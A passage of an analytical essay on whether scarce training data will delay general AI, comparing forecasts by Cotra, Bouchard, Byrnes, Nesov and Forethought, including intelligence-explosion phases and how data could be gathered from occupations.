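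The retrospective also rules out the shortest horizon, on the grounds that AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't generally intelligent. This seems to confuse METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person, with Cotra's effective horizon, which is how much experience goes into one training example. A model trained mainly on short examples may manage much longer tasks, a possibility Cotra listed in 2020. Nobody has tested her short-horizon estimate yet, because it requires 10³¹ FLOP, which is not reached until 2028 in the table, even with fast growth.

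Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt much too conservative. But programming has unusually plentiful data, so her mistake is weak evidence about skills with less data.

Forethought thinks it quite plausible that much of the measured progress in methods came from better data. If so, the rate of progress that made Cotra's forecast wrong partly reflects improvements in data, and anyone who projects that rate forward is assuming that data will keep improving as quickly.

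### Four conclusions from the same gap

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AI timelines, puts the chance of general intelligence before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. By Bouchard's definition, a generally intelligent system must learn new things quickly, so a huge collection of slowly learned skills doesn't count. Bouchard calculates that AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a professional StarCraft player, even assuming the player had practised for 23 years. With the better-supported figure of 13,300 years of practice for AlphaStar, the ratio falls to about 580. This correction barely weakens the argument, because 23 years is far longer than any professional has practised.

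Bouchard's best examples are skills that leave almost no records. Most psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded to protect privacy, which makes therapy hard to teach even to students. A learner that needs a thousand times as many examples as a student has no obvious way to learn it. Later results have weakened other parts of the argument. In late 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had never produced one correct new idea in any field, and a system built partly on language models has since resolved nine of Erdős's problems.

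Byrnes agrees that present methods lack something fundamental, but he thinks the missing algorithm could be very cheap to run. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) starts from Cotra's estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. That much computation cost about $10 million at 2019 prices. Cotra had multiplied the total by about 1,000, partly because existing models need far more data than a person does. Byrnes thought the factor should be less than one, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly instead of simulating the brain. A laptop can likewise multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

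Cotra had objected that several companies could already afford such a training run and none had produced transformative AI. Byrnes replied that nobody can run an algorithm before someone discovers it. His whole argument rested on assumptions he didn't fully share, chiefly that such an algorithm exists and that people will eventually find it. The argument may be right, but it gives no date for the discovery. Its main effect on a forecast is to add some chance that transformative AI arrives suddenly in any given year.

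A third view is that most of the gap disappears under fair comparison. Adults bring decades of learning to a new task and have much larger networks. Tesla's Hardware 4 car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while a brain has around 150 trillion connections. Billions of miles of driving data may partly make up for the smaller network. People who hold this view expect known methods to close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation to reduce the data needed. For example, Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can learn how related documents differ and use this to write new training documents. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as many distinct documents.

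There are sometimes savings in both. Lee and colleagues (2026) had models first read 160 million tokens of grid patterns generated by simple rules. The models then learned from ordinary text in about a third less time. But the known savings don't close the gap between how much Qwen3 reads and how much a child does. A bigger network needs about a seventh as much text under the standard scaling law, and the best claim for getting more out of a fixed text is tenfold. Multiplied together, these still leave a factor of several thousand. Priors would have to account for most of the rest, and nobody has measured how much they do.

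Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, thinks larger models may reach general intelligence even if they still learn inefficiently. He expects this to happen at some point as models grow from about ten trillion weights to a quadrillion, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks making up for the inefficiency. He thinks hardware that can handle a quadrillion weights will be widely available in three to five years. These models would still learn deep skills slowly, so he doubts that they would lead quickly to superintelligence. But he adds that someone could find a better learning method at any time and that developers could be using it in leading models within a year.

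On Nesov's route, a model with a quadrillion weights would need 20 quadrillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per weight. That is about 67 times Epoch's central estimate of usable public text. Designs that use only some of their weights for each token would need less, but most of the training data would still have to come from practice that machines generate and check, which is easy to arrange for mathematics and hard for psychotherapy.

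Bouchard and Nesov agree more than their forecasts suggest, since both expect scaled-up language models to remain slow learners. Nesov would call such models a hobbled form of general intelligence, while Bouchard would not call them general intelligence. They disagree about how far scaling can go. Bouchard cites Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning again by the same factor as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

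### Forethought's three phases

In a September 2026 analysis, Forethought divides the future into three phases and asks whether scarce data would delay each one. In the first phase, companies keep scaling until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems doing this research improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre, without many more chips. In the third, AI learns the thousands of jobs in the rest of the economy.

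The analysis covers the first phase in the least detail. Data shortages in that phase are plausible, according to the analysis, and might cause a significant delay, depending on how well reinforcement learning generalises. The scarcity argument is strongest here, because agents still depend on people for much of the judgement in open-ended research. The more confident conclusions about the later phases therefore apply only if companies get past the first.

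The second phase starts at what Forethought calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Together they might provide ten times the research effort, because each is good at what the other does badly. If half of progress depends on research effort and half on computing power, software would then improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten is 3.2).

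Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold this phase back, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and better software needs less data and computation to reach the same ability. But some improvements show their value only in larger training runs, and this exception could matter a lot. If progress would be half as fast without growing runs, the explosion might never accelerate. Forethought classes this as a shortage of computing power, though the larger runs would also need more data.

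#### Data better than human work

So far companies have improved training data mostly by drawing on quality that already exists. They filter out bad web pages, pay experts for demonstrations and build practice tasks out of real software. Forethought calls the best data quality this approach can reach the human-quality ceiling. To go beyond it, AI has to make training examples better than any that people have produced. It can do so by thinking for a long time about each problem, then training the next model to reach the same answers quickly. AlphaZero learned from its own search in this way. People can often set problems they couldn't solve and check the answers, which also helps.

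Making data better than what experts produce is harder than copying experts, so Forethought expects progress to slow as AI passes human level, but still to accelerate after that. Suppose the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months, and the step from there to superintelligence one month. If making better data adds 50% to both, they take six months and a month and a half, and the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

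The conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly the same. In this example, acceleration would stop if making data slowed the second step more than four times as much as it slowed the first. That seems unlikely in mathematics, where Lean checks a superhuman proof as reliably as a student's. It is more likely for research plans or business strategy, where people now judge the examples and would become less able to do so as the examples improved. Forethought offers some evidence that the effect is small, since companies have been getting closer to the ceiling in many areas for years, plausibly without any slowdown.

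#### The paradigm tax

AI can work with transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use them. When AI invents a replacement, no such writing about it will exist. An AI that matched human researchers on transformers could do worse than them on the new design. Forethought calls this drop in performance the paradigm tax.

AI could write up its invention for the next model to study, but an inefficient learner gets little from a few papers. The Kalamang experiments support this, since the models hardly used the grammar book's explanations. To teach a new technique, AI would have to produce many varied examples of people or programs using it. A company could instead avoid unfamiliar techniques, but it would then miss some of the best ones.

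Forethought gives two reasons why the paradigm tax wouldn't prevent acceleration, and either would be enough. In its summary, it says each new design would arrive without human writing, so the tax would slow every step about equally. In its longer discussion, it says companies would eventually develop learning methods that need no such writing, which would end the tax. People face a version of the tax too, because nobody has ten years' experience of a technique invented last month, but thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once. Forethought would be surprised if the paradigm tax and the quality ceiling together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

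### Can inefficient learners discover efficient learning?

Much of this depends on AI finding a learning method about as efficient as a person's. In the comments under Dwarkesh Patel's essay, one reader called the plan circular because it relies on systems that can't learn as people do to work out how people learn. Another replied that an inefficient system could still stumble on an efficient method, and that its inefficiency would only make the search take more resources. The first answered that evolution had succeeded by building a different kind of thing, not just by searching harder with the old kind.

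A researcher can discover an ability that the researcher lacks, just as evolution produced people with survival and reproduction as its only feedback, so there is no logical circle. The practical objection is more serious, because research into learning methods may itself be one of the skills with too few examples to learn from.

One part of that research is easy to score, however. Researchers can keep a small training set fixed, try a new method and measure how well the resulting model does, as the BabyLM Challenge and Q Labs already do. AI agents have done well at this kind of research. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is the right one, and testing each takes 100 chips for a day. A company with 100,000 chips could test them all in ten days. If each test instead needed all the chips for a month, the same search would take more than 800 years.

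So the objection depends on whether small tests can identify the right method, and they may be unable to. Gwern's proposed training method would perform badly for most of its run, and agents that choose methods by their scores would drop it early. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up on ambitious ideas after small, unrepresentative tests.

A reader of Forethought's analysis also argued that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so the judgement of an AI that learns slowly would go out of date as soon as progress accelerated. Forethought replied that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data for some time, and that without people, AI could get by with constant checking and very long thinking. This is a reasonable account of how AI could reach parity, but research can go only as fast as people can while they supply the judgement.

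AI might also learn to learn efficiently without anyone inventing a method for it. Language models developed the ability to learn from their prompts during ordinary training. Forethought thinks an improved version of this ability could let AI learn a job as it works, provided the model can store its progress as internal "thoughts" instead of words. This is the meta-learning Cotra had in mind, so her question about how long the training examples would have to be applies here too.

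### Gathering data after deployment

An efficient learning method discovered in a data centre would still have to work outside it. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. The transformer was first used for text and is now also used for images, sound and robots. Similarly, human learning evolved for hunting, but people also use it for string theory. AI companies could also test for transfer by developing a method on programming and mathematics, trying it on *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and old government computer systems, and keeping only methods that work on all of them.

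These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will learn there from little data. Transformers that control robots still need thousands of hours of recordings. AlphaZero's method works for both chess and Go partly because both have exact rules that a computer can run, and DeepMind needed human games and a different method for StarCraft. Testing on many kinds of digital tasks would be good evidence, but these tasks all give fast, easily obtained feedback, which much real work lacks.

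The amount of data needed per job looks manageable if the learner is efficient. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. An event that happens once in a 30-year career would appear about eleven times, and a good learner might need no more than that. But four months of recordings wouldn't show whether a decision had worked out three years later, so the long-horizon problem would remain for jobs that depend on such decisions.

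Companies may also refuse to share their records, which often give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a private model that only the owner of the data can use. It also gives an example of how bargaining could fail, in which three companies make bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the holdout could take $4 of that because the others would need what it had. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others sell first. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, but guesses that competition would overcome most resistance, and that in competitive industries AI would automate most work within a year of the explosion.

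### Uneven automation

Without an intelligence explosion, data will probably determine the order in which AI takes over work. Cotra expected methods like those of 2020 to automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work. She was thinking of work that divides into short, repetitive pieces, such as customer service, routine programming and scheduling. AI could transform these occupations and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar one.

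The remaining human work would then limit the gains. If AI took over 80% of the hours in a project and did that work instantly, the same people could finish at most five times as many projects. If it took over 90%, they could finish at most ten times as many. AI research faces the same limit, so a shortage of examples for a small part of the work could slow all of it.

Inefficient learning alone doesn't protect a job, because a company pays for the training only once. Suppose it costs $300 million to collect enough demonstrations of a job. A million call-centre workers on $50,000 a year cost employers $50 billion annually, so the data would pay for itself in days. For 500 specialists on $100,000, it would take six years, even if running the model were free. The specialists would therefore be safer, but only until data collection became cheaper or their job started to resemble one AI had already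 learned.

Some people think AI can automate nearly everything this way, because it is so much faster and cheaper than a person that it can succeed despite learning badly. Bouchard replies that most jobs keep presenting new situations, and that a system that can't adapt will fail at those jobs. Both can be right about different jobs, so any date for general intelligence depends heavily on how it is defined. An AI that does most of today's office tasks could arrive many years before one that can learn any job as quickly as a new employee.

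### Which forecasts count the data

Few forecasts include a separate term for the supply of data. Cotra's model counts the examples a learner needs, but only to estimate how much computation training requires. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch's GATE use the same method. The growth rate behind the 2030 date comes from spending, the price of computation, the length of training runs and progress in methods. Extrapolations of METR's time horizons project the effect of recent improvements in data forward without separating it from other causes of progress.

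Epoch models the supply of text to predict when it will run out, not when AI will become general. Forethought considers data in every phase and sets a rough limit on the delay, but gives no equation or date. Bouchard treats scarcity as decisive, but bases the probability on personal judgement.

A forecast could account for the supply of data with a simple calculation. Suppose a skill takes a million examples to learn with present methods, only 1,000 exist, and people can record 1,000 more each year. If learning never becomes more efficient, the wait is 999 years. If the number of examples needed halves every year, the wait is about seven years, because by then the skill needs about 7,800 examples and 8,000 exist. Doubling the rate of recording shortens that wait by less than a year. The date depends far more on how quickly sample efficiency improves, and Forethought says it is unclear how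 much the sample efficiency of training has improved.
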